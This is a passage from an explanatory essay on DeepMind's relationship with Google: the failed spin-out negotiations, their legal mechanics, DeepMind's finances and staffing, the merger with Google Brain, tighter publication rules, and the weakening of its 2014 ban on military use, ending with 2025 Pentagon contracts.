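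The bigger problem with the board was that Alphabet would still have been the sole shareholder, so it could have dismissed the directors. Without some protection against this, the 3-3-3 board would have lasted only as long as Alphabet wanted it to. English law allows such protection. In *Bushell v Faith* (1970), two sisters tried to remove their brother as a director of a company in which each of the three held 100 of the 300 shares. The company's articles tripled a director's votes whenever the shareholders voted on dismissing him, so he won by 300 votes to 200, and the House of Lords upheld the result. DeepMind's lawyers could have given the independent directors one special share with enough votes to block a dismissal. Alphabet would then no longer have been the sole shareholder, and could not have rewritten the articles alone.

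### Page and Pichai

In 2016 the founders took the idea to Larry Page, by then Alphabet's chief executive, and after several meetings they had a term sheet. The timing was favorable, since DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best Go players in Seoul in March, in a match that Hodson says 280 million people watched. Page was also a sympathetic person to deal with. His father had studied neural networks in the 1960s, and Page had said early in his career that he built Google solely to found an AI company.

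In November 2016 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and David Drummond, Alphabet's chief legal officer, reversed course. They could do so because English courts do not usually enforce term sheets, or even promises to keep negotiating. In *Walford v Miles* (1992), the owners of a photographic business agreed to deal with only one buyer, then sold to another. The House of Lords held that a bare agreement to negotiate could not bind them, because each side may pursue its own interests and walk away. DeepMind was in a weaker position than the disappointed buyer because Google already owned it.

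Page and Pichai had different jobs, which may explain much of the disagreement. Page ran a holding company and could see DeepMind as one promising venture among several, while Pichai ran Google, the business that funded them all. If DeepMind moved out of Google, Pichai would lose direct authority over some of the best AI researchers just as he was saying publicly that Google's future depended on AI.

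### Google's case

Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021) repeats Pichai's remark that AI was the key to Google's future. He had good reasons for saying so. Google moved its translation service to neural networks in the same month he and Drummond turned against the spin-out. In 2017 its voice assistant began using WaveNet, a DeepMind program that generates speech. DeepMind also worked on battery life for Android phones and on cooling Google's data centres, and said in 2016 that it had cut the energy bill for cooling by 40%.

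Some of these examples support Google better than others. Google's own researchers, not DeepMind's, had rebuilt the translation service. Some insiders told Hodson that the data-centre savings were overblown, since Google had been using algorithms to run its centres efficiently long before it bought DeepMind. Google could have managed without DeepMind's contribution to its products in 2016, but Pichai was thinking about what DeepMind might produce later.

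If Google had let DeepMind go and kept a licence to use its inventions, the arrangement would have worked for existing programs such as WaveNet. For future inventions, the two sides would have had to choose between a licence that listed the permitted uses, which might leave out the most valuable one, and a licence for any use, which would have given the founders little of the protection they wanted. A licence would also not have let Google decide what DeepMind worked on next. If AI was going to be used in every Google product, that control was worth more than any single program.

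Google also had a simpler, financial objection. It had paid hundreds of millions of dollars for DeepMind and had covered its losses ever since. According to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), the founders' options included a partial spin-out and a legal form used by non-profit groups, neither of which made financial sense to Google. Alphabet's directors owe duties to all its shareholders. Page and Sergey Brin could outvote the rest, but a shareholder could still have sued if the directors gave up a valuable company for too little.

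Pichai's commercial judgement has held up well. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) reports that OpenAI began a "code red" effort at the end of 2025 to keep up with Google DeepMind's Gemini model. This does not answer the founders, who had never doubted that AGI would be valuable and thought its value was a reason not to leave it with one corporation.

### Five billion dollars

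After the reversal, Hassabis and Suleyman planned to raise $5 billion and leave Google. In January 2017 Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, pledged $1 billion. He could probably afford it, because Microsoft had completed its $26 billion purchase of LinkedIn the month before.

Hoffman was a surprising ally. Mallaby accuses him of double-crossing Hassabis after the SpaceX meeting, but also reports that Hassabis and Suleyman recruited him for their own attempt to break away from Google only seventeen months after that meeting. Either Hassabis was no longer angry or he needed the money badly enough to ignore his anger.

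Pledges may also not be paid in full. OpenAI's backers announced commitments of $1 billion in 2015, but the non-profit eventually received about $130 million. DeepMind needed five times the amount OpenAI had announced, and the sources do not name anyone who would have provided the other $4 billion.

Would $5 billion have been enough? DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017 and £477 million in 2019, which is growth of about 30% a year. Suppose that the losses had kept growing at that rate and that the new company had needed to cover them all from 2017 onwards. At $1.30 to the pound, the bill would have been:

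$367m + $477m + $620m + $805m + $1,047m + $1,361m = $4.68 billion by the end of 2022

The founders would have had six years to reach AGI, find customers or raise more money. The money would have run out early in 2023, just as the success of ChatGPT was making the field far more expensive, and it would have run out sooner without the fees that other Alphabet companies paid DeepMind.

Some people at DeepMind may have thought six years was plenty. In *The Race for AI Supremacy* (Hendrix, 2024), Olson told Hendrix about a former executive who remembered managers saying, apparently seriously, that they would probably not have to worry about raising money in the next few years because AGI would abolish the economy. This is one executive's memory of one conversation, and Hassabis, who had once had to close a company, may have been more cautious.

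Even with the money, the founders could not have taken DeepMind with them unless Google, which owned the shares, agreed to sell. If it refused, Hassabis and his colleagues would have had to resign and start again, leaving behind the code, the patents and the trained networks. They could have used what they knew, but not Google's confidential information. English courts will also restrain a rival that gets an unfair head start by organising a mass departure. In 2008 the High Court granted such an order against Vestra, a new wealth management firm, after dozens of staff had left the bank UBS to join it. Google could have sought a similar order. Resigning would also have put the unpaid part of the founders' earn-outs at risk.

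The $5 billion was therefore most useful as a threat. Axios, drawing on Mallaby, says that lawyers and bankers worked for three years to push Google into letting DeepMind go. The founders could have resigned without Google's permission, so such a long effort makes more sense if they wanted Google's consent all along and hoped that a credible alternative would help them get it.

### What the founders wanted to become

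By this time they wanted something more ambitious than an Alphabet company with a balanced board. They had in mind a company limited by guarantee, a form common among British charities and clubs. Such a company has no shares, only members, who each promise to pay a small sum, often £1, if it fails. The members vote on the matters that shareholders would otherwise decide, including the choice of directors. Giving the company money, however large the sum, does not bring a vote unless the giver is also made a member.

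The independence of a company limited by guarantee depends on who its members are. Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway tracks, is such a company. It used to have dozens of members, many of them from the public, but now has only one, the transport secretary. The government controls it as completely as Google controlled DeepMind. If DeepMind had become a company limited by guarantee with Google as its only member, very little would have changed.

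The founders proposed making DeepMind a "global interest company", bound by a public-interest charter and paying no dividends, so that nobody could profit by owning it. Olson described it to Hendrix as rather like a charity or a United Nations body. An ethics board would govern the company and decide what to do if it ever reached AGI. DeepMind approached Barack Obama, Al Gore, and people connected to the UN and to universities. Some agreed to serve, by Olson's account, but she did not say which ones.

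English law has no global interest company. The founders probably adapted the name from the community interest company, which Parliament created in 2004 for businesses with a social purpose. Community interest companies have an "asset lock", which stops them from giving their property away except for the benefit of the community, and a public regulator can step in if they try. DeepMind's version would have had to get the same effect from its articles and contracts, without a regulator to enforce them. Three quarters of the members of a company limited by guarantee can ordinarily change its articles, so DeepMind would also have needed some protection against its own trustees changing them.

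| Structure | Who would choose the directors | Who could receive profits | What power Google would keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly owned subsidiary (DeepMind's actual position) | Google | Google | Almost complete control, subject to the 2014 contract |
| Alphabet company with a 3-3-3 board | DeepMind and Alphabet would have three seats each; who would choose the independents is unknown | Alphabet | Three votes of nine, and possibly the right to dismiss the board |
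| Company limited by guarantee | The members | The members, unless the articles forbid it | Whatever votes it had as a member |
| Global interest company | Unknown; an outside ethics board would govern it, according to Olson | Nobody | Its rights under any licence, and its power as the main source of money |

Every route to independence except mass resignation needed Google's agreement, including becoming a company limited by guarantee. The usual way to become one is to form a new company and transfer the old one's business to it. Under British employment law, the staff's contracts would move automatically, but the patents and code would move only if their owner signed them over.

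The structure also had a drawback for staff, because a company without shares cannot give its researchers any. Other laboratories could offer stock on top of a high salary, and the stock might be worth far more than the salary. DeepMind would have had to match those offers entirely in cash or rely on its researchers to accept less for the sake of the mission. OpenAI began as a non-profit but set up a for-profit arm in 2019 because it could not raise enough money without one.

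### Aviemore

Pichai responded with a compromise that would split DeepMind in two. The researchers pursuing AGI would move into the new structure, and the applied group, which turned research into products, would stay with Google. On paper, this gave each side what it cared about most. Google would keep the work that was already useful, and the founders would get outside control over the work that might become dangerous.

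The dividing line would have been hard to maintain. WaveNet went from a research paper to Google's voice assistant in about a year, and it is unclear which half of DeepMind should have owned it. The split also affected the founders unequally, because Suleyman ran the applied group and might have ended up inside Google while the independent laboratory he had argued for continued without him.

In June 2017 DeepMind's leaders told their staff about the plan at a gathering in Aviemore, a resort in the Scottish Highlands. Google rejected the draft within days.

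Announcing an unsigned deal looks like a bad mistake. The leaders may have thought that only the details were left. They may also have hoped that Google would find it harder to back out once the whole company was expecting independence. If so, that hope failed at once, and Hassabis now had to keep his researchers patient while the lawyers began again. He seems to have managed it. Hodson's sources for his 2019 article included current and former employees, but the article does not mention the plan. For a large staff to keep such a secret for so long is good evidence of the loyalty that was supposed to be DeepMind's main strength in the talks.

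### The $15 billion term sheet

The founders tried again and in 2018 got as far as a presentation to Alphabet's board. Under the new term sheet, which was much more generous than any before it, Google would let DeepMind leave and give it $15 billion over ten years. Olson is presumably referring to this when she writes, in *AI's Journey from Good Intentions to Supremacy and Exploitation*, that Hassabis "even got the search giant to agree" to a spin-out resembling a non-governmental organisation. But she reported in the Wall Street Journal that Google turned the founders down. Both accounts can be right if Google accepted the main points and then declined to sign a binding contract.

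Google's real concession in offering $15 billion was to keep funding DeepMind after giving up control of it. Google was already covering DeepMind's losses and expected them to rise, so it would have spent the money anyway. If the losses had grown by 30% a year from 2018, $15 billion would have covered them for almost nine years.

DeepMind's independence would still have been limited. If the $15 billion came in yearly instalments, Google could have threatened to withhold the next one, and DeepMind, with no shares to sell, would have struggled to replace it. The founders could have asked for a contract that forced Google to pay regardless of what DeepMind decided. Google would then have had good reason to ask for guaranteed access to the technology in return, which would have brought back the problem of the licence.

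The sum also looks much smaller now than it did then. Axios reports that OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026. With $1.5 billion a year, DeepMind could have continued to do excellent science, but it could not have trained the largest models without more money, very likely from another technology company.

The deal failed after April 2018. The only reason on record comes from people familiar with the talks, who told Olson three years later that Google had put too much money into DeepMind for the founders' structure to make sense. But Alphabet's board already knew how much DeepMind cost when it heard the presentation, so this can hardly be the whole explanation. Pichai had opposed the spin-out in 2016 and perhaps never changed his mind.

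### Who needed whom?

Google could get most of what it wanted even if the talks failed, because it would still own DeepMind's shares, patents and code and hold its employees' contracts. The founders had to persuade Google to give something up, and they had little to offer in exchange except a promise to stay.

That promise was valuable. Hodson wrote that many employees felt closer to Hassabis and his mission than to Google, and that Google would rather have them working for it indirectly than lose them to Facebook or Apple. At Harrison's earlier figure of $10 million per scientist, Google would have lost $1 billion if a hundred of them had left, and its rivals would have gained most of that value.

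But it was hard to believe that Hassabis would leave, because he would have lost Google's computers. Hodson thought in 2019 that he was unlikely to go, and Pichai could have seen that too. Hassabis stayed on as chief executive until August 2026, when he became chairman, as Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported. The researchers also had reasons to be careful. They had good salaries and interesting work, and some had earn-outs. Even those who admired Hassabis might have hesitated to follow him into a company with one billionaire's pledge and no computers.

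DeepMind's reputation also helped it. It made Google look good when newspapers were accusing Google of invading people's privacy and spreading fake news, and a public quarrel over who should control AGI would have been embarrassing. The founders could use the threat of such a quarrel only once, and the quarrel would have hurt DeepMind too. Hodson pointed out that DeepMind's good publicity needed "constant replenishment". AlphaGo could not impress Alphabet's directors for ever, and each new success cost more.

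Delay mostly hurt the founders, because DeepMind would need more money to survive alone as it grew. Ruth Porat, Alphabet's chief financial officer, had already put Google Fiber, a loss-making internet service, on hold, and AI researchers wondered privately whether DeepMind would be "Porated" next. Google did not need to threaten to do so. In November 2018, a few months after the $15 billion deal collapsed, Google took over DeepMind's health division, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. DeepMind said everyone had agreed to the change. People close to the health team told Hodson that it had angered the staff and that more of them planned to leave. If so, Google had decided that it could accept some resignations.

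### Suleyman leaves

In August 2019 DeepMind put Suleyman on leave. *Google DeepMind Co-Founder Placed on Leave From AI Lab* (Turner and Bergen, 2019) reported that this followed controversy over some of the projects he had led. A spokeswoman said he was "taking time out right now after 10 hectic years". That December he announced he was moving to Google. Sifted, a news site about European start-ups, noted speculation that tensions between DeepMind and Google were the cause, but said the reason was unclear. Silicon UK's *DeepMind Co-Founder Suleyman Departs For Investment Firm*, written when he left Google for the venture capital firm Greylock, mentions his struggles to ensure that Google used DeepMind's AI ethically and staff complaints about an aggressive management style. The complaints are enough to explain the leave without any dispute over DeepMind's independence.

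Whatever the cause, DeepMind lost Suleyman, the founder who had done much of its bargaining. In December 2019, the same month he announced his move, it also lost its best ally when Page stepped down as Alphabet's chief executive. Pichai took over while continuing to run Google. In 2016 the founders had been able to go over Pichai's head to Page, but now only Alphabet's board was above him, and it had already heard their case.

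### The end of the talks

Hassabis told the staff on a video call in late April 2021 that the negotiations were over, and Olson's report appeared on 21 May. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* quotes her as writing that DeepMind and Google had been negotiating "for years" and that Google had called off the talks. Very little is known about what they discussed after the 2018 deal collapsed. Mallaby describes three years of work by lawyers and bankers, which would have ended in about 2019 if it began with the 2016 term sheet. The talks may therefore have nearly stopped some time before the call.

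Several readers who commented on Slashdot had no sympathy for the founders. One wrote that they had taken Google's money in 2014 and now wanted to be free again. This complaint is fair about the shares, which Google had bought outright, but less fair about control of AGI. If Hodson's source was right, Google had agreed in the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement not to have that control. In that case, the founders spent six years asking for a stronger version of something Google had already promised them, which suggests that they did not much trust the promise.

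Hassabis also said on the call that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and how Google used it. Olson identified the board as the Advanced Technology Review Council, which was reportedly Google's "highest review board", according to The Verge. The council's job was to review new projects and products across the company. Suleyman was already a member, as a Google executive, and Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, was about to join. Earlier in May, Google had announced that it would double the size of its AI ethics team and bring its AI ethics research together.

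Unlike the board that Obama or Gore might have joined, the council was made up of people who worked for the company whose projects they were judging. Most of them reported, directly or indirectly, to Pichai. Olson's article did not mention what had happened to the ethics and safety board that Google had agreed to in 2014.

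## London, separate status and freedom to publish

When the spin-out talks ended in April 2021, DeepMind was still a British company with its own accounts and a London headquarters, as the founders had wanted in 2014. Google has kept both the separate company and the London headquarters. But by 2024 the British company itself employed none of DeepMind's researchers, and since August 2026 the person running Google DeepMind has worked in California.

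### From losses to profit

The table shows how DeepMind's finances changed. The 2017 figures are Hodson's, and the turnover for that year is the amount DeepMind billed to other Alphabet companies. ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* gives the turnover for 2019 and 2020. The later figures come from two sets of accounts that DeepMind filed, the *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024), which covers 2022 and 2023, and the *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024.

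| Year | Turnover | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | £54m | −£282m |
| 2019 | £266m | −£477m |
| 2020 | £826m | £44m |
| 2022 | £1,081m | £61m |
| 2023 | £1,527m | £113m |
| 2024 | £1,325m | £174m |

Google covered much of DeepMind's early losses with loans. In 2019 an Irish company in the Google group cancelled about £1.1 billion of this debt. The cancellation mostly moved money within the group, but it would have mattered a great deal if DeepMind had become independent, because the debt was about four times DeepMind's turnover that year.

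DeepMind made its first profit in 2020, when its turnover more than tripled. It gave no specific reason for the increase, and ITPro mentioned a suspicion of creative accounting. The suspicion is understandable, because DeepMind's income comes from its owner. In the accounts for 2022 to 2024, all of the turnover is payment from other companies in the group for research and development. Google therefore decides, within limits, whether DeepMind makes a profit.

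Tax rules require companies in the same group to charge each other roughly what unrelated companies would charge, so that they cannot shift profits to wherever taxes are lowest. When one company in a group commissions research from another, it commonly repays the costs and adds a percentage. DeepMind's turnover exceeded its administration expenses by 7% in 2022, 10% in 2023 and 19% in 2024, which looks like some version of this method. If so, DeepMind makes a profit whether or not its research succeeds, and the profit is poor evidence that it could support itself by selling to outsiders.

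Other group companies also bill DeepMind for things they supply. DeepMind attributed a £277 million fall in its expenses in 2024 to a drop in these "recharges". Its turnover fell by £202 million in the same year. Neither fall necessarily means that DeepMind did less research, because Google can change which company pays for what.

DeepMind paid a dividend of £175 million for 2023, more than that year's profit, although its founders had wanted to turn it into a company that paid no dividends. Google also promised in writing to support DeepMind for at least another twelve months, so that the directors could sign the 2024 accounts assuming it would stay in business. Parent companies often give such promises, and this one does not mean that DeepMind was in trouble. But its total assets of £687 million would have covered only about seven months of expenses. DeepMind no longer had losses for Google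 to cover, but Google could still put pressure on it by ordering less research.

### Who the company answers to

Large British companies must explain each year how their directors have carried out their duty to promote the company's success. In DeepMind's statement for 2024, *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*, the directors wrote that other Alphabet companies directly employed the workforce. Managers made the day-to-day decisions and reported to Alphabet's board on research collaborations, business relationships and compliance. DeepMind's two directors, Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan, neither of whom was a founder, received the same information.

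Much of this is standard wording for a subsidiary, and the directors had written almost the same thing the year before, but it still makes clear that Alphabet was in charge. The directors did not mention the ethics and safety board in either year's report. This is only weak evidence that the board no longer existed, because the company's sole shareholder belonged to Alphabet and would already have known about any board.

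The sentence about the workforce may matter more. In 2014 the researchers worked for the company Google was buying, so their contracts came with it. If Alphabet sold DeepMind now, the researchers would stay with their current employers unless Alphabet arranged for them to move too. DeepMind listed its reliance on other group companies for staff as a business risk, warning that it would suffer if those companies failed to attract and keep talented people.

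The arrangement may also affect who owns the technology. Another Alphabet company now employs the researchers, so their inventions ordinarily belong to it first. Contracts within the group could pass those rights to DeepMind, but they could equally pass them to Google, since companies that pay for research usually own the results. The Ethics and Safety Review Agreement reportedly protected DeepMind's intellectual property, but that protection would do little for new inventions that never belonged to DeepMind. The accounts do not show who ends up with the rights, and the agreement may have defined DeepMind's technology more broadly than what DeepMind itself owns.

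### The merger with Google Brain

Google took the health unit out of DeepMind in 2018. In 2023 it made a much larger change, merging its main AI research team, Google Brain, with DeepMind. *Google DeepMind*, by Pichai and Hassabis, announced the merger in April, five months after the launch of ChatGPT. Hassabis became chief executive of the new unit, Google DeepMind, and Pichai told staff that its research would "help power the next generation of our products and services". Jeff Dean, who had inspected DeepMind's code before the sale, became Google's chief scientist, reporting to Pichai. His first project with Hassabis, a series of models that could handle images and sound as well as text, became Gemini.

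The merged unit got a new board, but not the kind the founders had asked for in 2014. In a note to staff published by Google DeepMind (2023), Hassabis said a Scientific Board would oversee the progress and direction of research. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had worked on DeepMind's Atari research, would lead the board and choose its members with Hassabis, Legg, Dean and Zoubin Ghahramani, who had led Brain. All five worked for Google, and Hassabis said the members would represent the groups being merged.

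A year later Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that Google Research's remaining model-building teams and its Responsible AI teams would move to Google DeepMind. By August 2026 the unit also ran the Gemini app. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026), Hassabis told his staff that they had become "the AI engine room of Google".

Yet DeepMind reported that the merger had "no impact on the operations of the company". This is more plausible than it sounds because the name now refers to two things. DeepMind Technologies Limited is the British company that Google bought, which has no foreign branches and sells research to the rest of the group. Google DeepMind is a division of Google with about 6,000 people in several countries. The division's costs cannot be determined from the company's accounts.

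The double meaning of "DeepMind" makes it unclear what the 2014 promises cover. When Hassabis described the limits on use in 2015, he applied them to technology coming out of DeepMind, which was clear at the time. It is much less clear whether they apply to Gemini, which might fall outside them if they covered only what DeepMind Technologies Limited owned. If they covered everything Google DeepMind built, they would extend to nearly all of Google's most advanced AI, and to Brain's own inventions, such as the Transformer, the type of neural network behind modern chatbots, which Google had owned without any conditions. Google could fairly reply that it had never agreed to conditions that broad.

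A third possibility is that the promise covered the technology Google bought in 2014 and anything developed from it. Lawyers often write licences that cover anything "derived from" the original, and Gemini surely derives in part from DeepMind's work. But training adjusts all of a model's weights together, so nobody could separate what came from London from what came from Brain. Such a clause would have to apply to the whole model or to none of it.

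Patent law might also have helped Google. Under the Patents Act 1977, each co-owner of a British patent may use the invention without the other's permission unless they have agreed otherwise. If DeepMind and another Google company had patented a method together, that company could have used it without asking DeepMind, or any board that controlled DeepMind's share. Co-owners of the copyright in software, however, generally need each other's consent to use it.

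If the 2014 agreement was still in force in 2023, Google's lawyers had good reason to change it before the merger. Nobody has reported whether they did. In his message to staff, Pichai promised "more capable systems more safely and responsibly" but did not mention the conditions of the sale.

### London

London at first gained power from the merger with Brain. DeepMind had grown from about 50 people in 2014 to more than 1,000 by the time ITPro reported on its 2020 accounts, with smaller offices in Paris and Alberta. Now Brain's researchers in California also answered to Hassabis, who had stayed in London after the acquisition and led Google's main AI effort from there.

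The movement back began in June 2025. According to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025), Pichai gave Kavukcuoglu the new title of chief AI architect to get DeepMind's models into Google's products faster. Reuters said Kavukcuoglu was to move from London to California. He would report directly to Pichai in the new job and still report to Hassabis as DeepMind's chief technology officer.

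On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu took over, reporting to Pichai as a senior vice president rather than as chief executive, and was put in charge of Gemini, the Gemini app and frontier research. Hassabis would advise from Platform 37, the division's new offices in King's Cross.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Behind the exit of DeepMind's CEO* that three DeepMind engineers said power was shifting to Mountain View and the laboratory was losing some of its independence. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Another said that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. A Google spokesperson disputed that power was moving, saying that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership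 and autonomy in research.

The most important fact is that the head of the division now reports to Pichai, according to Google's own announcement, and has his office in Mountain View, according to Nolan. This does not depend on the three anonymous engineers, who cannot speak for 6,000 people. The spokesperson may still be right that most senior people work in London. Nobody has published a count of leaders or staff in each city, and a count would not show who makes the important decisions.

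Google also had commercial reasons for the change. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates, and one engineer told Nolan that Google's usual response to a failing project was "a huge reorg". The departures of well-known London researchers are harder to interpret. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, left for Anthropic, as did two of his AlphaFold colleagues. Employees blamed such exits on things that have little to do with London: burnout, frustration at falling behind and the chance to get rich from shares in companies about to go public.

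Whether Google kept its promise about London depends on what it promised. If it promised to keep DeepMind's headquarters there, it has done so for nearly thirteen years and has just moved the staff into a new building. If it promised the founders that London would direct the research, that was largely true until 2025 and has been much less true since August 2026.

### Publishing

Freedom to publish does not appear in any known account of the 2014 terms, whether from The Information's insiders, Hassabis or Hodson. It was almost certainly a practice that Google allowed rather than a term of the deal.

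DeepMind had good reasons to publish. It recruited from universities, where researchers build careers on their papers, and it had already published its Atari work a month before the sale. By 2020 it had published more than a thousand papers, thirteen of them in *Nature* or *Science*. But the founders may not have wanted a guaranteed right to publish. Promising openness would have made it harder for the board to control dangerous technology, because armies and careless rivals could also read the papers.

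In 2019, researchers were already complaining to Hodson that they needed layers of internal approval before they could submit a paper to a journal or conference. DeepMind said it was concerned that careless publicity about AGI would frighten people. Hodson thought the controls also helped DeepMind manage the press, and warned that too much secrecy could weaken staff loyalty.

By 2025 competition had become the main reason for limiting publication. That April the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with current and former researchers, that DeepMind had made its approval process stricter and would hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. In this field, that is long enough for a rival to lose much of the benefit of reading a paper. The Transformer helps explain the change, because Google published the design in 2017 and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT.

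One employee also told the newspaper that DeepMind had blocked a paper that compared Gemini unfavourably with OpenAI's GPT-4. That complaint is more serious than one about delaying a paper to protect an invention, because blocking this paper would hide a product's faults from its users. The employee said that DeepMind had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT, to avoid looking hostile. DeepMind acknowledged that it was changing its policies but said its teams could still publish. Researchers who disliked the new rules had no known acquisition term to enforce, so they could argue with their managers or leave.

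DeepMind has remained more open in biology than in chatbots, though less so than before. It released the code for AlphaFold 2 with the paper in 2021. In May 2024 it published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* without the code, which it released to academics six months later, after scientists protested. Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company, which Hassabis also runs, had a commercial interest in AlphaFold 3. In September 2026 DeepMind released its predictions for about nine billion possible single-letter changes to human DNA.

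## The ban on military and surveillance use, 2014 to 2026

On 27 April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Google DeepMind's Gemini models on the department's classified networks. Hassabis had said in 2015 that the terms of the sale ruled out military and intelligence use of anything coming out of DeepMind. Google has never announced that this condition ended. In 2018 it published separate rules for all its AI, and in 2025 it dropped the parts on weapons and surveillance. Many accounts treat those rules and the 2014 condition as a single promise, which makes it hard to tell when Google stopped keeping the 2014 condition.

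### Project Maven and the rules of 2018

In March 2018 the news site Gizmodo revealed that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. The military used the analysis to help choose targets, according to Fortune (2026). About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to cancel the contract, and by May some had resigned over it, as Gray (2018) reported in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*. In June Google said it would not renew the contract.

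Maven probably did not break the 2014 condition. Google said it had supplied TensorFlow, its free machine-learning software. TensorFlow came from Google Brain, which was then a separate team from DeepMind. The condition covered only DeepMind's technology, so the rest of Google had been free to work for the Pentagon until the protest stopped it.

Google published its AI Principles a few days later. Its list of "Applications we will not pursue" included weapons built or used mainly to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google also said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. That October it withdrew from the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract. Turner (2026) attributes the withdrawal to the principles in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, although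 Google said at the time that it also lacked some of the necessary government certifications.

In July 2018 DeepMind and its three founders signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the "development, manufacture, trade, or use" of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Jeff Dean signed too, but Google did not.

| Promise | What or whom it covered | Uses ruled out | Who could change it |
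|---|---|---|---|
| Condition of sale, 2014 | Technology coming out of DeepMind | Military and intelligence use | The parties to the contract, whoever they were |
| AI Principles, 2018 | All of Google's AI | Weapons meant to injure people, and surveillance that breaks international norms | Google alone |
| Weapons pledge, 2018 | The people and organisations that signed | Lethal autonomous weapons | Nobody, but any signatory could abandon it |

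Of the three commitments, the 2014 condition covered the least technology but ruled out the most uses. Using a DeepMind program to analyse the drone video for Maven would have broken the condition but not the pledge, because people still chose the targets. The AI Principles are harder to apply, because a program that spots vehicles does not itself injure anyone but arguably "directly facilitates" injury if officers use its results to decide what to bomb. A program that handled an army's payroll would have broken the 2014 condition but neither the pledge nor the AI Principles.

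Gemini makes the 2018 wording even harder to apply, because a general model's principal purpose is not to be a weapon. Google could have sold Gemini to the Pentagon for office work without changing the AI Principles, but a sale that let the Pentagon choose any use would have been harder to reconcile with them.

### The letter of May 2024

The 2023 merger made DeepMind responsible for the models that Google's cloud business sold, and that business had military customers. In 2021 Google and Amazon had signed a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. On 16 May 2024, 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the staff, signed a letter calling on the company to drop its military contracts, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*. The Verge's *Google DeepMind staff call for end to military contracts* quotes the signatories as writing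 that they were not concerned with "the geopolitics of any particular conflict", though they linked to an article about Google's work for Israel.

TIME, which broke the story that August, reported that the signatories wanted DeepMind's leaders to investigate whether armies and arms makers were using its technology through Google's cloud, to cut off any that were, and to create a body to prevent such use in future. Google replied that it followed its AI Principles. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) quotes Google's standard answer on Nimbus, which is that the work is "not directed at" sensitive military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence. That wording describes the contract's aim but does not limit what the customer does. Breese also reports that the contract bars Google from denying its services to particular parts of the Israeli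 government, which would leave it little power to turn away the defence ministry.

DeepMind replied at a staff meeting in June 2024. According to notes that TIME saw, Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, said that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance. The signatories had asked about military customers of every kind, but her answer was close to the narrower rule in the AI Principles. It would have allowed a defence ministry to rent Gemini to summarise its reports, which the condition that Hassabis described in 2015 would have forbidden. DeepMind's management therefore seems to have stopped applying the 2014 wording by the middle of 2024, eight months before Google changed its published rules.

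### The new AI Principles

On 4 February 2025 Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, announced the rewritten AI Principles in a joint post. The new version no longer included the list of applications that Google would not pursue.

| Subject | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | None whose main purpose or implementation is to injure people | No specific rule |
| Surveillance | None "violating internationally accepted norms" | No specific rule |
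| Risk of harm | Go ahead only if the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks" | Go ahead where the likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks" |
| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles | Human oversight and other checks to "align with" widely accepted principles |

Hassabis and Manyika wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They argued that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together on AI that "protects people, promotes global growth, and supports national security".

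That April, Hassabis told TIME, "Nothing's changed about our principles." He said the fundamental test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm. Alex Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind, thought the claim could not be true, because Hassabis had just removed the bans on weapons and surveillance.

Hassabis was partly right, because the 2018 rules did contain the test he described, in nearly the same words. But they also contained bans that applied however large the benefits were, and those bans were gone. A company with only the balancing test can approve any weapon if it trusts the customer enough to decide that the benefits outweigh the risks.

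Hassabis gave a better argument for flexible rules in a passage from Mallaby's book that Turner quotes. He said it was "not realistic to create bright-line principles years in advance", since one would probably draw the lines in the wrong places. A complete ban on weapons, for example, would rule out systems that shoot down missiles aimed at a city, though many opponents of autonomous weapons would accept them. Turner made an exception for such systems when he drafted rules for Google. But flaws in a rule are a reason to improve it, and Hassabis and Manyika did not propose any specific limit to replace those they removed.

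### The Pentagon's demand

In July 2025, five months after the new principles, Google signed its first large agreement for military AI. The Pentagon gave Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. More than 400 pages of the contract documents became public after a lawsuit by The Intercept, an investigative news site. Biddle (2026) reported there, in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, that the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The applications ranged from logistics to military intelligence and "warfighting". In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, an AI service for its roughly three million staff, with Gemini as the first available model.

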